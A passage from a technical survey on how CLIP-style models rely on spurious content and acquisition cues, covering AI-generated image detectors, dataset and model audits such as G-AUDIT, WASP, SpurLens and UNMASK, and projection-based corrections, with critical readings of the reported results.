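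*NS-Net* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,000 photographs with 1,000 generated pictures. CLIP's features for the two sets formed separate clusters when the generator's prompts were unrelated to the photographs, but the clusters overlapped when the prompts were captions of the photographs. Some of CLIP's apparent ability to separate real from generated pictures may therefore come from differences in subject matter. However, the evidence consists of two-dimensional plots, which can distort the distances between points.

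Faces are a different case because identity should hardly predict the label in the standard training set, FaceForensics++. It contains 1,000 real videos and fakes made by altering them, so the same people appear in both classes. If identity still harms detection, it probably does so by masking the traces of manipulation, rather than by predicting the label as a water background predicts waterbirds.

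### Semantic fallback

Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Detectors Forget Forensics* that CLIP's features stay organized by content even after fine-tuning on real and fake images. When the traces of generation are weak or unfamiliar, the detector relies on content instead, which they call semantic fallback.

To measure it on faces, they define the identity similarity gap:

ΔS = (average cosine similarity of two images of the same person) − (average cosine similarity of two images of different people)

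If the features held only traces of manipulation, the gap would be close to zero. The table shows the gap in the last layer of CLIP's image encoder, before and after fine-tuning on FaceForensics++.

| Test data | Frozen CLIP | Fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 0.333 | 0.317 |
| Celeb-DF v2 | 0.385 | 0.398 |
| DFDC | 0.392 | 0.413 |

Fine-tuning barely changed the gap, which fell on the familiar data and rose on the other two sets. Shuai and colleagues also draw a conclusion from the direction of these changes, but the shifts are only 3% to 5% of the original values and could be noise.

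A large gap doesn't necessarily hurt detection. If identity takes up a hundred dimensions and a clean real-or-fake signal takes up one more, a linear classifier can use that one and ignore the rest. So Shuai and colleagues also looked at which images the detector gets wrong.

### Content and detection errors

They first averaged frozen CLIP features for each person in the training data and found the main directions in which these averages differ. For any image with feature vector f, they then computed the share of its squared length that lies along these directions:

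r = ‖UUᵀf‖² / ‖f‖²

The columns of U are the identity directions, so UUᵀf is the part of f that lies along them. On all three datasets, this part made up a larger share of f, on average, for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones.

This link doesn't show that content caused the errors. Suppose an image has a content component of length 3 and, at right angles to it, a trace of length 1. The content share is 9/10, or 90%. Halving the trace's length raises the share to 9/9.25, or 97%, without changing the content. Images with weak traces would be harder to classify and have a higher content share, even if the detector ignored content.

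Shuai and colleagues provide better evidence with an intervention. They replaced each frozen feature vector f with f − λUUᵀf, where UUᵀf is the identity component and λ sets how much of it they subtract. They then trained a linear classifier on the results for two passes through FaceForensics++.

| Value of λ | Score on FaceForensics++ | Score on Celeb-DF v2 | Score on DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing subtracted) | 84.8 | 66.4 | 65.7 |
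| 0.2 | 85.3 | 67.4 | 67.0 |
| 0.4 | 84.2 | 66.9 | 66.5 |
| 0.6 | 85.3 | 66.8 | 65.8 |
| 0.8 | 85.1 | 67.8 | 66.2 |

Every λ above zero helped on the two unfamiliar datasets, but by 1.4 points at most, and larger values didn't consistently help more. The classifier also still had access to identity information, which only λ = 1 would remove completely. With λ = 0.8, a fifth of the component remains, and the classifier can restore the original scores by making the matching weights five times as large. The small gains probably depend on the short training, which gave the classifier little time to make that adjustment.

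### Subtracting the dominant directions

The correction that Shuai and colleagues propose, geometric semantic decoupling, works inside the network during training. It relies on singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components along perpendicular directions and ranks them by size. The method works as follows:

1. It runs each batch of pictures through two copies of CLIP's image encoder, one frozen and one trainable.
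2. At each of the last four layers, it stacks the frozen copy's patch vectors from the whole batch into a matrix. It decomposes this matrix and keeps the 64 strongest directions, which it treats as content.
3. It finds the part of the trainable copy's features that lies along these directions, and computes the share r of their squared length that this part accounts for.
4. It subtracts λ times this part, where λ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ar + b))). Each layer learns its own a and b, which start at 2 and 1.
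5. It trains the second copy to classify the pictures as real or fake from the corrected features.

If a feature vector is (4, 1) and its first coordinate lies along a content direction, its content share is 16/17, or 94%, so λ starts at about 0.95. The corrected vector is roughly (0.2, 1), with a content share of about 4%.

Shuai and colleagues subtract only part of the content, a fraction λ, because some content directions may also carry traces. They model the error on new data as a constant plus (1 − λ)²A + λ²B, where A reflects the error from keeping content and B the error from losing useful information. The best λ is then A / (A + B), so if A is three times B, λ should be 0.75. They assume this error model rather than derive it, so it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't prove that partial subtraction is best.

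The method reportedly raised the AUC for whole videos from 93.4 to 96.3 in face-forgery detection, and accuracy on synthetic images from 93.6% to 96.3%. The starting figures closely match the averages for Effort, a rival method, on the same 38 test sets, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the subtraction. In another comparison, which tested each encoder with and without the method, the average AUC on five face datasets rose from 88.8 to 94.4 with CLIP, and by about four to five points with two other encoders.

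It is less clear that the gain comes from removing content. Subtracting only the strongest direction gave an average frame-level AUC of 91.4, compared with 91.7 for subtracting 64 directions. One direction can't describe much of what distinguishes one face from another. The method as described also doesn't subtract the average patch vector before the decomposition. If the patch vectors are off-centre, as Levi and Gilboa found for CLIP's output, the strongest direction may be mostly this average, which all pictures share.

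The amount of subtraction also made little difference. Average accuracy on five face datasets was 83.0% with λ fixed at 0.05, 83.9% at 0.8, and 84.2% with the adaptive version. An otherwise identical run with λ = 0 would show how much the subtraction at 0.05 contributes. Subtracting random directions of the same size would test whether removing content specifically matters.

The content directions depend on the other pictures in the batch, which could be a problem in practice. Estimating them from each test picture separately removes this dependence. Doing so lowered the average frame AUC only from 92.7 to 92.4, but made the decomposition about 15 times slower.

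### Removing what a caption describes

NS-Net uses captions to identify an image's content. BLIP writes the captions, and CLIP's text encoder turns each batch of them into vectors. NS-Net then projects the image vectors onto the null space of the caption vectors, the set of directions at right angles to all of them. With a single caption vector along (1, 0, 0), an image vector (0.8, 0.1, 0.6) becomes (0, 0.1, 0.6). Projections can also correct text-based classifiers without retraining, but NS-Net fine-tunes the image encoder together with the projection.

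The projection removes a lot of content, but a good deal survives. Applied to frozen CLIP, it reduced zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 72.04% to 15.36%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

NS-Net also builds its input from the picture's most and least detailed patches in random order, and it uses a contrastive loss that groups real pictures together and generated ones together. The table shows average accuracy on two benchmarks after training on pictures from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4.

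| Version | AIGCDetectBench | AIGIBench |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three parts | 81.2% | 71.4% |
| Projection only | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| Patches and contrastive loss | 87.5% | 80.4% |
| All three | 93.2% | 87.0% |

The projection added four to eight points in both comparisons, which is stronger evidence for removing content than the linear-classifier test on faces. On pictures from eight diffusion generators, it also raised UnivFD's accuracy from 66.8% to 80.7%. VIB-Net, a detector that already suppresses some content, gained only 2.2 points, as expected if both methods remove similar information.

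But detectors that remove content can still fail on unseen sources. On AIGIBench, NS-Net caught 92% to 100% of the pictures from each of 13 generators and editing tools. On two sets of generated pictures from social media and online art communities, it caught 18.4% and 8.9%. One likely reason is that websites compress pictures, which damages the traces. Even mild JPEG compression lowered NS-Net's average accuracy on AIGIBench from 87.0% to 68.9%.

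### Shuffling the picture

Another way to suppress content is to cut each training picture into squares and rearrange them at random. This breaks up the scene but keeps the fine texture within each square. In *When Semantics Regulate*, Chu, You and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-based detector on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on GenImage, which covers eight generators. Shuffling the squares raised average accuracy from 81.72% to 90.12%.

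They also trained the encoder's shallow, middle and deep layers separately. On images from unfamiliar generators, shuffling raised accuracy from 68% to 84% when only the deep layers were trained, and from about 67% to 75% when only the shallow or middle layers were. This fits the view that reliance on content is a problem mostly in the deep layers.

Chu and colleagues nevertheless keep the deep layers frozen in their final method, SemAnti. They argue that the content structure in these layers stabilizes the detector as long as training doesn't tie it to particular scenes. Their evidence for freezing the layers is weak, since it raised accuracy only from 89.66% to 90.12%.

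They also conclude that the benefit of shuffling is largely unique to CLIP, because four other detectors did worse or failed to train on shuffled pictures. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* reports that two of these, FatFormer and AIDE, also use CLIP features, so the difference may lie in how the detectors use CLIP. Accuracy also depends heavily on the size of the squares. With one encoder, average accuracy over two benchmarks was 85.7% for 14-pixel squares and 77.7% for 16-pixel squares.

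In NS-Net, shuffling made little difference compared with cropping the centre of the picture. Accuracy fell from 89.1% to 87.3% on one benchmark and rose from 75.9% to 76.9% on the other. The projection may already have removed most of the content that shuffling would disrupt.

### The case for keeping content

Zhiyuan Yan and colleagues (not Jiazhen Yan's NS-Net group) take the opposite view in *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2024), which presents their method, Effort. They attribute detectors' failure on new generators to the narrow range of fakes in the training data. An ordinary detector quickly learns the few patterns these fakes share and treats everything else as real, including fakes from new generators.

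They want to keep CLIP's knowledge of content because it lets the detector compare generated and real images of the same subject, such as dogs. This could matter if a trace depends on the subject. Very smooth skin, for instance, is normal on a dolphin but suspicious on a bear.

Effort applies singular value decomposition to the weight matrices in CLIP's attention layers. It freezes the strongest components of each matrix and trains only the rest, which by default is the single weakest component. Extra penalties keep the components perpendicular and preserve their overall size. Training changes about 190,000 of the encoder's roughly 300 million parameters.

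Zhiyuan Yan and colleagues measure how much of CLIP's structure remains after training by counting how many directions account for 90% of the variation in the features. They compare Effort with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to each frozen weight matrix.

| Training | Directions, faces | Score, faces | Directions, general pictures | Accuracy, general pictures |
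|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | – | 479 | – |
| Effort | 159 | 95.6 | 316 | 95.2% |
| LoRA | 137 | 89.4 | 304 | 93.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 57 | 85.7 | 238 | 86.2% |

Detectors that kept more directions through fine-tuning did better. But preserving them isn't enough, because UnivFD leaves CLIP's features untouched and scored only 81.0% on the general pictures. Part of Effort's advantage also seems to come from changing the model very little. LoRA scored 93.5% at its best setting, and Effort's score fell from 95.2% to 92.1% when it trained 256 components per matrix instead of one.

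Effort and geometric semantic decoupling contradict each other less than their descriptions suggest. Effort preserves the strongest components of the weights, while geometric semantic decoupling subtracts the strongest directions of the features, and the two may not match. A network could therefore keep its original weights almost intact and still have content subtracted from its output. DGS-Net is designed to do both, by steering training away from directions estimated from captions and towards useful ones from a frozen copy of CLIP.

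### What would settle the disagreement

The published comparisons favour removing content, but they depend on thresholds and averages. When Jiazhen Yan and colleagues retrained Effort on their own data, its average accuracy on AIGCDetectBench was 87.8%, compared with 93.2% for NS-Net. But Effort's average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was slightly higher, at 99.7 against 99.2. Effort therefore separated real from generated pictures about as well as NS-Net, but at its threshold it misclassified more generated pictures as real.

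The accuracy figure also counts real pictures as only one of 18 categories, so a detector that labelled every picture as generated would score 94.4% and beat both. Giving real and generated pictures equal weight reduces NS-Net's lead from 5.4 points to about two. Thresholds may also explain much of the benefit of shuffling, which raised accuracy by 8.4 points but average precision by only two.

Results from different papers are even harder to compare. On the UniversalFakeDetect benchmark, Shuai and colleagues report 74.6% for their CLIP baseline, while Zhiyuan Yan and colleagues report 86.2% for fully fine-tuned CLIP. That 11.6-point gap is much larger than the 2.1-point gap between Effort (95.2%) and geometric semantic decoupling (97.3%).

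Both sides may be partly right. *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026) argues that detectors overfit to content and to the patterns of particular generators, and trains a detector to rely less on both. *Out-of-distribution AI-generated image detection with zero-phase deconvolution for residual whitening* (2026) gives the detector only each picture's residual noise, which contains little of the picture's content. Removing source-specific patterns from that noise improved generalization further, so content wasn't the only obstacle.

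A decisive experiment would train all the methods from the same encoder on two versions of the data. In one, real and generated images would show the same subjects. In the other, most real images might show cats and most generated ones dogs. The test would use generators not seen in training, include real images of dogs and generated images of cats, and set each detector's threshold on separate data.

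If content is the main shortcut, subtracting it should help far more after training on the skewed version, and subtracting random directions shouldn't help. If the narrow range of fakes is the main problem, Effort should help in both versions, and its advantage should shrink as more generators are added to the training data. Effort should also be compared with a control that trains one of the strongest components instead of the weakest. If the control worked equally well, the benefit would come from training so little of the network rather than from preserving CLIP's information about content.

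## Audits: finding shortcuts without knowing them in advance

An audit examines a dataset or a trained model for cues that researchers didn't plant, such as the watermark on ImageNet's carton images. It still needs a list of candidate cues, which may come from image metadata, captions or a language model's suggestions, and it misses any cue that isn't on the list.

### Decodable cues and cues that affect decisions

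A cue is decodable if a simple classifier can predict it from the embedding. It affects decisions if changing only the cue changes the class the model picks. Many audits show only that a cue is decodable.

Suppose the first coordinate of an image vector represents the type of bird, positive for waterbirds, and the second represents the camera, 0.3 for smartphones and −0.3 for other cameras. The sign of the second coordinate always shows whether the camera was a smartphone. But if the text vectors are (1, 0) for "waterbird" and (−1, 0) for "landbird", a waterbird scores 0.6 for "waterbird" whether its image vector is (0.6, 0.3) or (0.6, −0.3), so the camera has no effect.

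With text vectors at (0.4, 0.9) and (−0.4, −0.9), the same waterbird scores 0.51 in the smartphone picture and −0.03 in the other picture, which the classifier gets wrong.

### Auditing the data

In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues reported that networks trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied partly on text markers in the images. If most of the positive X-rays come from one hospital, that hospital's marker predicts the diagnosis. Palepu and Beam's planted symbols imitate this situation.

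Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, note that researchers found earlier shortcuts of this kind by inspecting images by hand. Their procedure, G-AUDIT, searches the dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. It rates each recorded attribute on two scales:

- **Utility** is the amount of information that the attribute gives about the label.
- **Detectability** is how well a network can infer the attribute from the image.

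An attribute can be a shortcut only if it has utility, meaning that it helps to predict the label, and a network can detect it. The table shows the results for ISIC 2019, a dataset of 25,331 pictures of skin lesions that the researchers divided into malignant and benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
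| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes with the highest utility describe the picture file rather than the patient. Drenkow and colleagues had resized and cropped all pictures to the same resolution, so the network must have detected the original size from other traces. They suggest that size and year are proxies for the type of camera or the clinic.

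An attribute with high utility may still be a legitimate cue. Age, for example, is a real risk factor for skin cancer, so someone who knows the task has to judge each result. A model may also be unfair with respect to an attribute that has zero utility. Skin colour doesn't predict malignancy in this dataset, but a model could still do worse on skin colours that were rare in its training data.

Drenkow and colleagues estimated the possible damage by adding an artificial attribute whose utility they could adjust. When its utility matched that of year and image size, the worst-case drop in AUC was about 0.2. This is an approximate upper limit, not a loss measured in a model that relied on the year.

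G-AUDIT therefore shows that a dataset contains a shortcut, but not that a model uses it. *Data AUDIT* (2023), the method's predecessor, provides some evidence on that link. It checked a similar screening method against results from hundreds of trained models and found that the method reliably identified almost imperceptible artefacts that caused bias.

The search also covers only attributes that someone has recorded. Pictures of suspicious lesions sometimes include a ruler, which could become a cue for malignancy, but rulers aren't among the attributes in the table. Drenkow and colleagues also left out pictures with missing attribute values. This could hide a cue, because missing values were among the most detectable potential shortcuts in their audit of intensive care records.

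### Camera and compression traces in embeddings

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether 47 image encoders retain traces of how a picture was taken and processed. They recompressed ImageNet pictures with six JPEG settings and trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from each embedding. Guessing would be right 17% of the time, but accuracy exceeded 80% for some CLIP-style encoders.

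Camera settings are harder to test because photographers use different cameras for different subjects, so a classifier could infer the camera from the subject. The researchers therefore masked the central 95% of each picture. The classifier still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time for every CLIP-style encoder and more than 30% for some, compared with 11% for guessing.

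These tests show that the traces can be decoded. To find out whether they affect decisions, Ramos and colleagues classified each test picture by the labelled pictures most similar to it. In one version, the labelled pictures of the correct class had the same compression as the test picture, and those of all other classes had different compression. The other version reversed this. If compression had no effect, accuracy would be the same in both, but it differed considerably for some encoders. CLIP-style encoders were affected most, and encoders trained on images alone were affected least.

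Accuracy was only slightly lower when the labelled pictures had random compression settings than when all pictures had the same setting. Compression therefore causes errors mainly when it is correlated with the class.

Cameras had a similar effect. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one picture of each pair to search for the other. One encoder found the match almost every time when the other candidates came from a different type of camera than the search picture, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type. Suppose the true match has a similarity of 0.90 and a picture of a similar scene has 0.88. If sharing a camera type with the search picture adds 0.04, the wrong picture rises to 0.92 and ranks first.

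Neither test compares pictures with class names. The results show that the traces affect decisions based on similarity between images, but in zero-shot classification they might shift the scores of all classes equally, which would leave the predicted class unchanged.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, a follow-up from August 2026, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues argue that encoders learn the traces because camera and compression settings correlate with what a picture shows. In web data, for instance, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

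The researchers assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class and recompressed the training pictures. Each picture got its class's setting with probability p and a random one otherwise. As p increased, a classifier could more easily predict the compression setting from the networks' embeddings, and compression interfered more with recognition. Accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures but rose on test pictures compressed with their class's setting. Resizing and camera manufacturer also became easier to predict, although the researchers had tied only compression to the classes.

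This is good evidence that such correlations can create a shortcut, but weaker evidence that they explain the traces in existing encoders. With p = 0, compression was almost unreadable, and less readable than in a network trained on unaltered ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues attribute the difference to natural correlations in ImageNet. But the p = 0 network was trained on every class under all 22 settings, which would teach it to ignore compression even if ImageNet had no such correlations.

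Another of their results raises the same doubt. A network they trained on generated pictures that all had the same compression was about as sensitive to compression as one trained on ImageNet. They suggest that image generators reproduce the traces of real photographs. Another possible explanation is that networks respond to compression unless training teaches them not to.

The researchers trained CLIP on three sets of 6.4 million captioned pictures. Camera settings predicted the topic strongly in the first set, about as well as in the full data in the second, and weakly in the third. The settings interfered most with image matching after training on the first set and tended to interfere least after training on the third. A classifier's ability to recover the settings from the embeddings showed no such clear pattern, so testing that ability alone could have missed the difference in interference.

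Sensitivity to these traces may help networks detect generated images. The network trained on unaltered ImageNet detected them with an average accuracy of 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Stojnić and colleagues report that the networks more sensitive to compression did better.

### Splitting embeddings into concepts

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, split CLIP's image embeddings into 50 directions, which they call concepts. Their method works as follows:

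1. It stacks the embeddings of all pictures in a matrix and finds the 50 strongest directions by singular value decomposition.
2. It rotates these directions together so that each picture has large values on a few of them and values near zero on the rest. A picture at (0.71, 0.71), for example, moves to (1, 0) when the axes turn by 45 degrees.
3. It lists the text descriptions that best match each direction, which might all be about butterflies feeding on flowers.
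4. It sets the values of the spurious concepts to zero and rebuilds the embeddings from the others.

Random noise has no preferred directions, so rotating it makes no difference. The researchers used this to test whether the concepts could be noise. Embeddings of ImageNet pictures differed clearly from randomly rotated copies, while embeddings of pictures of pure noise did not. The test shows that the embeddings have real structure, but not which concepts are spurious.

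To choose which concepts to remove, Zhao and colleagues have to suspect a type of cue. For Waterbirds, they wrote descriptions that combine birds with backgrounds, and removed the concepts whose best-matching descriptions shared a background but named different birds. For iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photos from automatic cameras, they removed concepts that matched descriptions of locations better than descriptions of animals. For CelebA, they treated eyeglasses, rather than gender, as the spurious cue.

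The table shows zero-shot results. Recall is the share of a class's pictures that the classifier identifies, here averaged over all classes on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Embedding | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | iWildCam, accuracy | iWildCam, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8% | 38.1% | 74.2% | 6.23% | 0.002 |
| Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | 85.5% | 39.0% | 74.9% | 3.83% | 0.001 |
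| Rebuilt without spurious concepts | 89.6% | 60.7% | 75.1% | 18.8% | 0.006 |

On Waterbirds, rebuilding the embeddings alone barely changed the results, so the gain came from removing the concepts. This is evidence that those concepts affected the model's decisions. The evidence would be stronger if removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts produced a smaller gain.

Accuracy on iWildCam tripled to 18.8%, but the recall suggests the classifier still couldn't recognise most animals. The dataset has 182 classes, so a classifier that gave every picture the same label would have an average recall of 1/182, or about 0.005, but its accuracy would equal the share of pictures with that label. The rise in accuracy may therefore mean only that the classifier switched to more common labels.

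### Concepts in a classifier's weights

Many audits start from a model's errors. CCI, for example, attributes errors to regions of a picture. Such an audit can't find a cue that causes no errors in the available test pictures. If every fireman in those pictures appears with a fire truck, the audit can't show what the model does when the truck is missing.

*WASP* (Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues, 2024) examines a classifier's weights instead. The method starts with CLIP's text vectors as the class weights, then trains them on labelled pictures. Training moves the weights away from the class names and towards whatever helps predict the labels. A captioning model describes the training pictures, and software extracts candidate concepts from the captions. A language model and the WordNet database help remove concepts that name or describe a class.

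The remaining concepts should lie outside the meaning of every class. WASP scores concept i for class k as

score = wₖ · cᵢ − minⱼ (wⱼ · cᵢ)

where wₖ is the trained weight vector of the class, cᵢ is the text vector of the concept, and the minimum covers all classes. If "firemen" has a similarity of 0.30 to "fire truck", 0.05 to "peafowl" and −0.02 to the least similar class, it scores 0.32 for "fire truck" and 0.07 for "peafowl". WASP keeps the highest-scoring concepts for each class.

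The score uses the final weights, not their change during training. "Firemen" and "fire truck" have related meanings, so their text vectors may already have been close before training. Subtracting the score under the original weights would isolate what the classifier learned from the labelled pictures.

A high score also doesn't show that the concept can outweigh an object in a picture. Păduraru and colleagues tested this for a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. For each suspected cue, they generated 1,000 pictures of an animal with the cue and 1,000 without it, and checked them by hand.

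| Animal | Added cue | Correct without the cue | Correct with the cue | Wrong class linked to the cue | Share given that class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | Fire truck | 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword | 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster | 37.2% |

Part of the fall in accuracy could come from adding any large object, since the animal then takes up less of the picture. But a smaller peafowl wouldn't explain why the model answered "fire truck" 93.4% of the time. The other two cases are less clear, because newspapers often contain crosswords and shrimp look somewhat like lobsters. Repeating the peafowl test with people in other uniforms would show how much of the effect is specific to firemen.

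WASP needs a layer trained on labelled pictures, so these results don't describe plain zero-shot CLIP. The firemen also misled other networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 recognised 30.1% of the peafowl next to firemen, and the transformer Swin-B recognised 81.5%.

### Missed and hallucinated objects

Multimodal language models often don't provide class weights that an auditor could inspect, but anyone can ask them questions. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, use this to find cues for each kind of object:

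1. GPT-4 suggests 32 things that often appear with the object, such as a road for a fire hydrant. Filters remove parts of the object and cues that are hard to detect.
2. An open-vocabulary object detector scores every picture for each cue, and SpurLens selects the 50 or 100 pictures with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest.
3. The model answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the object is in each picture.
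4. SpurLens compares the share of "yes" answers in the two groups and reports the cue with the largest gap.

If all the pictures contain the object, the gap measures how much more often the model misses it without the cue. If none do, it measures how much more often the model hallucinates the object with the cue. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers with and without the strongest cue, averaged over 100 ImageNet classes or the MS-COCO classes.

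| Model | Object present, ImageNet | Object present, MS-COCO | Object absent, ImageNet | Object absent, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4 → 91.7 | 95.3 → 80.1 | 12.1 → 0.5 | 13.5 → 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0 → 83.3 | 96.9 → 86.4 | 18.8 → 1.9 | 6.8 → 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 90.6 → 72.9 | 95.0 → 80.0 | 9.0 → 0.5 | 18.1 → 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 93.0 → 77.3 | 95.6 → 79.6 | 18.4 → 1.0 | 21.8 → 2.7 |
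| GPT-4o mini | 95.7 → 83.8 | 88.0 → 67.6 | 5.2 → 0.2 | 11.2 → 1.4 |

Qwen3.5, released in 2026, still has large gaps. SpurLens chooses the cues separately for each model, so the figures can't rank the models.

Choosing the largest gap also exaggerates its size. If a model recognised 90% of objects regardless of the cue, with 50 pictures in each group, chance alone would give the gap a standard deviation of six points. The largest of 20 independent gaps would then average about 11 points. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and found evidence that the gaps aren't just chance, but the averages in the table are probably still too high. Using half of the pictures to choose the cue and the other half to measure its gap would remove this bias.

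The hallucination results are less vulnerable. If a model hallucinated an absent object in 1% of pictures regardless of the cue, the same calculation would give a largest gap of about four points, but the gaps on ImageNet range from 5 to 17 points.

The object detector could have shortcuts of its own. Human annotators agreed with it about the presence of the cue in 93% of the MS-COCO pictures they checked and 90% of the ImageNet pictures. For some cues, the researchers used human annotations to rank the pictures and found similar gaps.

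Even so, neither SpurLens nor CounterAnimal shows that the cue itself changes the answer. A hydrant in a warehouse, for example, may be smaller, darker or partly hidden, so the model might miss it for reasons other than the missing road.

To find where the problem arises, Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a vision encoder's output, without a language model. On a dataset of objects with strong cues, recognition fell by about six points on average when the cue was absent. Qwen2-VL had a gap of 5.9 points on the same dataset, so the image features alone could account for a gap of that size.

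### Testing a suspected cue by editing it out

A stronger test changes the cue and keeps the meaning of the input the same. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for text classifiers, where changing a few words may be enough. In its main task, a model must classify whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions are more common in training examples that contain the word "never", but that doesn't show that a model relies on the word.

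UNMASK searches for such patterns and tests them in three stages:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any input.
2. The programs run on the training data. UNMASK keeps patterns that are clearly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
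3. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the answer is still correct.

For example, "The shop opens every day" contradicts "The shop never opens on Sundays". Changing the second sentence to "The shop is closed on Sundays" removes "never" but keeps the contradiction. Suppose this edit lowers the classifier's probability for "contradiction" from 95% to 80%, a fall of 15 points. UNMASK counts a pattern as exploited if the average fall over many examples is large enough and statistically significant.

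Ten patterns passed the statistical stage. The edits confirmed that two language models trained on the same examples relied on most of them, nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of a contradiction by about ten, so an audit of the data alone would have ranked it as a serious risk, but neither model relied on it.

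UNMASK also found patterns in two collections of film reviews, but the edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words like "wonderful" express the sentiment that the classifier should recognise. The edit also has to preserve the sentiment, so it may replace one positive word with another. The result therefore shows that the classifier doesn't depend on those particular words, but they might still influence it in a misleading context.

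In a check of 100 accepted edits, only 94 kept the correct answer. An edit can also change the length or style of a sentence, and UNMASK removes several patterns at once when they occur together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each pattern. UNMASK misses patterns that don't fit into a short program, such as a general tone.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested UNMASK only on text classifiers, so nobody has used it to show that CLIP relies on a cue. A corresponding test for images would edit out a cue suggested by SpurLens or WASP and, as a control, make an equally large edit elsewhere in the image. If only the first edit changed the model's answer, the cue would be the likely cause. Several correction methods remove a suspected cue without first running this test.

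## Corrections that leave the model unchanged

A zero-shot prediction depends only on dot products between image and text vectors, so anyone who suspects a misleading cue can try to correct the vectors after the encoders have computed them. This takes little computation and no retraining. The methods differ in which vectors they change and what information about the cue they require.

### Projecting out the cue

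In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) describe the cue in words and remove the resulting direction from the class vectors. They first measured the cosine similarity between CLIP's class vectors and texts about the two Waterbirds backgrounds. "Landbird" scored 0.75 with land and 0.66 with water, while "waterbird" scored 0.65 with land and 0.70 with water.

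The correction multiplies each class vector by the matrix

P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

where the columns of A are the vectors of the background texts and I is the matrix that changes nothing. With a single background direction e of length one, this turns u into u − (u · e)e.

In the two-dimensional example, the waterbird on land is at (0.6, −0.8) and the text "waterbird" is at (0.6, 0.8), which gives a score of −0.28 and the wrong answer. If the background texts yield the direction (0.28, 0.96), about 16 degrees off the true background axis, the image's component along it is 0.6 × 0.28 − 0.8 × 0.96 = −0.6. Removing that component leaves (0.768, −0.224), which scores 0.28 for "waterbird" and −0.28 for "landbird", so the answer is correct. Rescaling the image to length one raises the winning score to 0.35 and doesn't change the order.

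This calculation projects the image, whereas Chuang and colleagues project the texts. The scores are the same either way because P₀ is symmetric, so v · (P₀u) = (P₀v) · u.

The estimated direction has to be reasonably accurate. If it were (0.6, 0.8), the projection would reduce the text vector to zero, and every image would score zero for both classes. In this example, the waterbird on land is classified correctly only if the estimate is within about 37 degrees of the background axis. An estimate from a text about water might be off by more than that if the text's embedding also reflects the birds that live there.

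Chuang and colleagues therefore add a second step, which they call calibration. They write pairs of texts that name the same class with different backgrounds, such as a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land. After the correction, the two should have nearly the same vector. The calibrated matrix is

P* = P₀ (I + (λ/|S|) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹

where S is the set of pairs, zᵢ and zⱼ are the vectors of a pair, and λ sets the strength. With a single pair that differs by a vector of length 0.5 and λ = 1,000, the new factor shrinks the component along that difference 251-fold. Calibration is thus almost a second projection, along directions that come from the classes in question.

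With a ResNet-50 image encoder, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 39.6% to 48.1% with plain projection and to 74.0% with calibration. On CelebA, plain projection lowered worst-group accuracy from 75.9% to 61.4%, while calibration raised it to 82.2%. With the larger ViT-L/14, calibration raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.3% to 68.8%. The paper's plain projection entry for this last test repeats all three numbers from the ResNet-50 test on CelebA, so it is probably a copying error.

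The method needs the names of the classes and backgrounds, but no images. However, Chuang and colleagues chose a λ of 1,000 after seeing worst-group accuracy rise with λ, and computing worst-group accuracy requires images labeled with both class and background.

### Asking a language model for the cues

Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, want to avoid having a person name the cue. Their method, RoboShot, works as follows:

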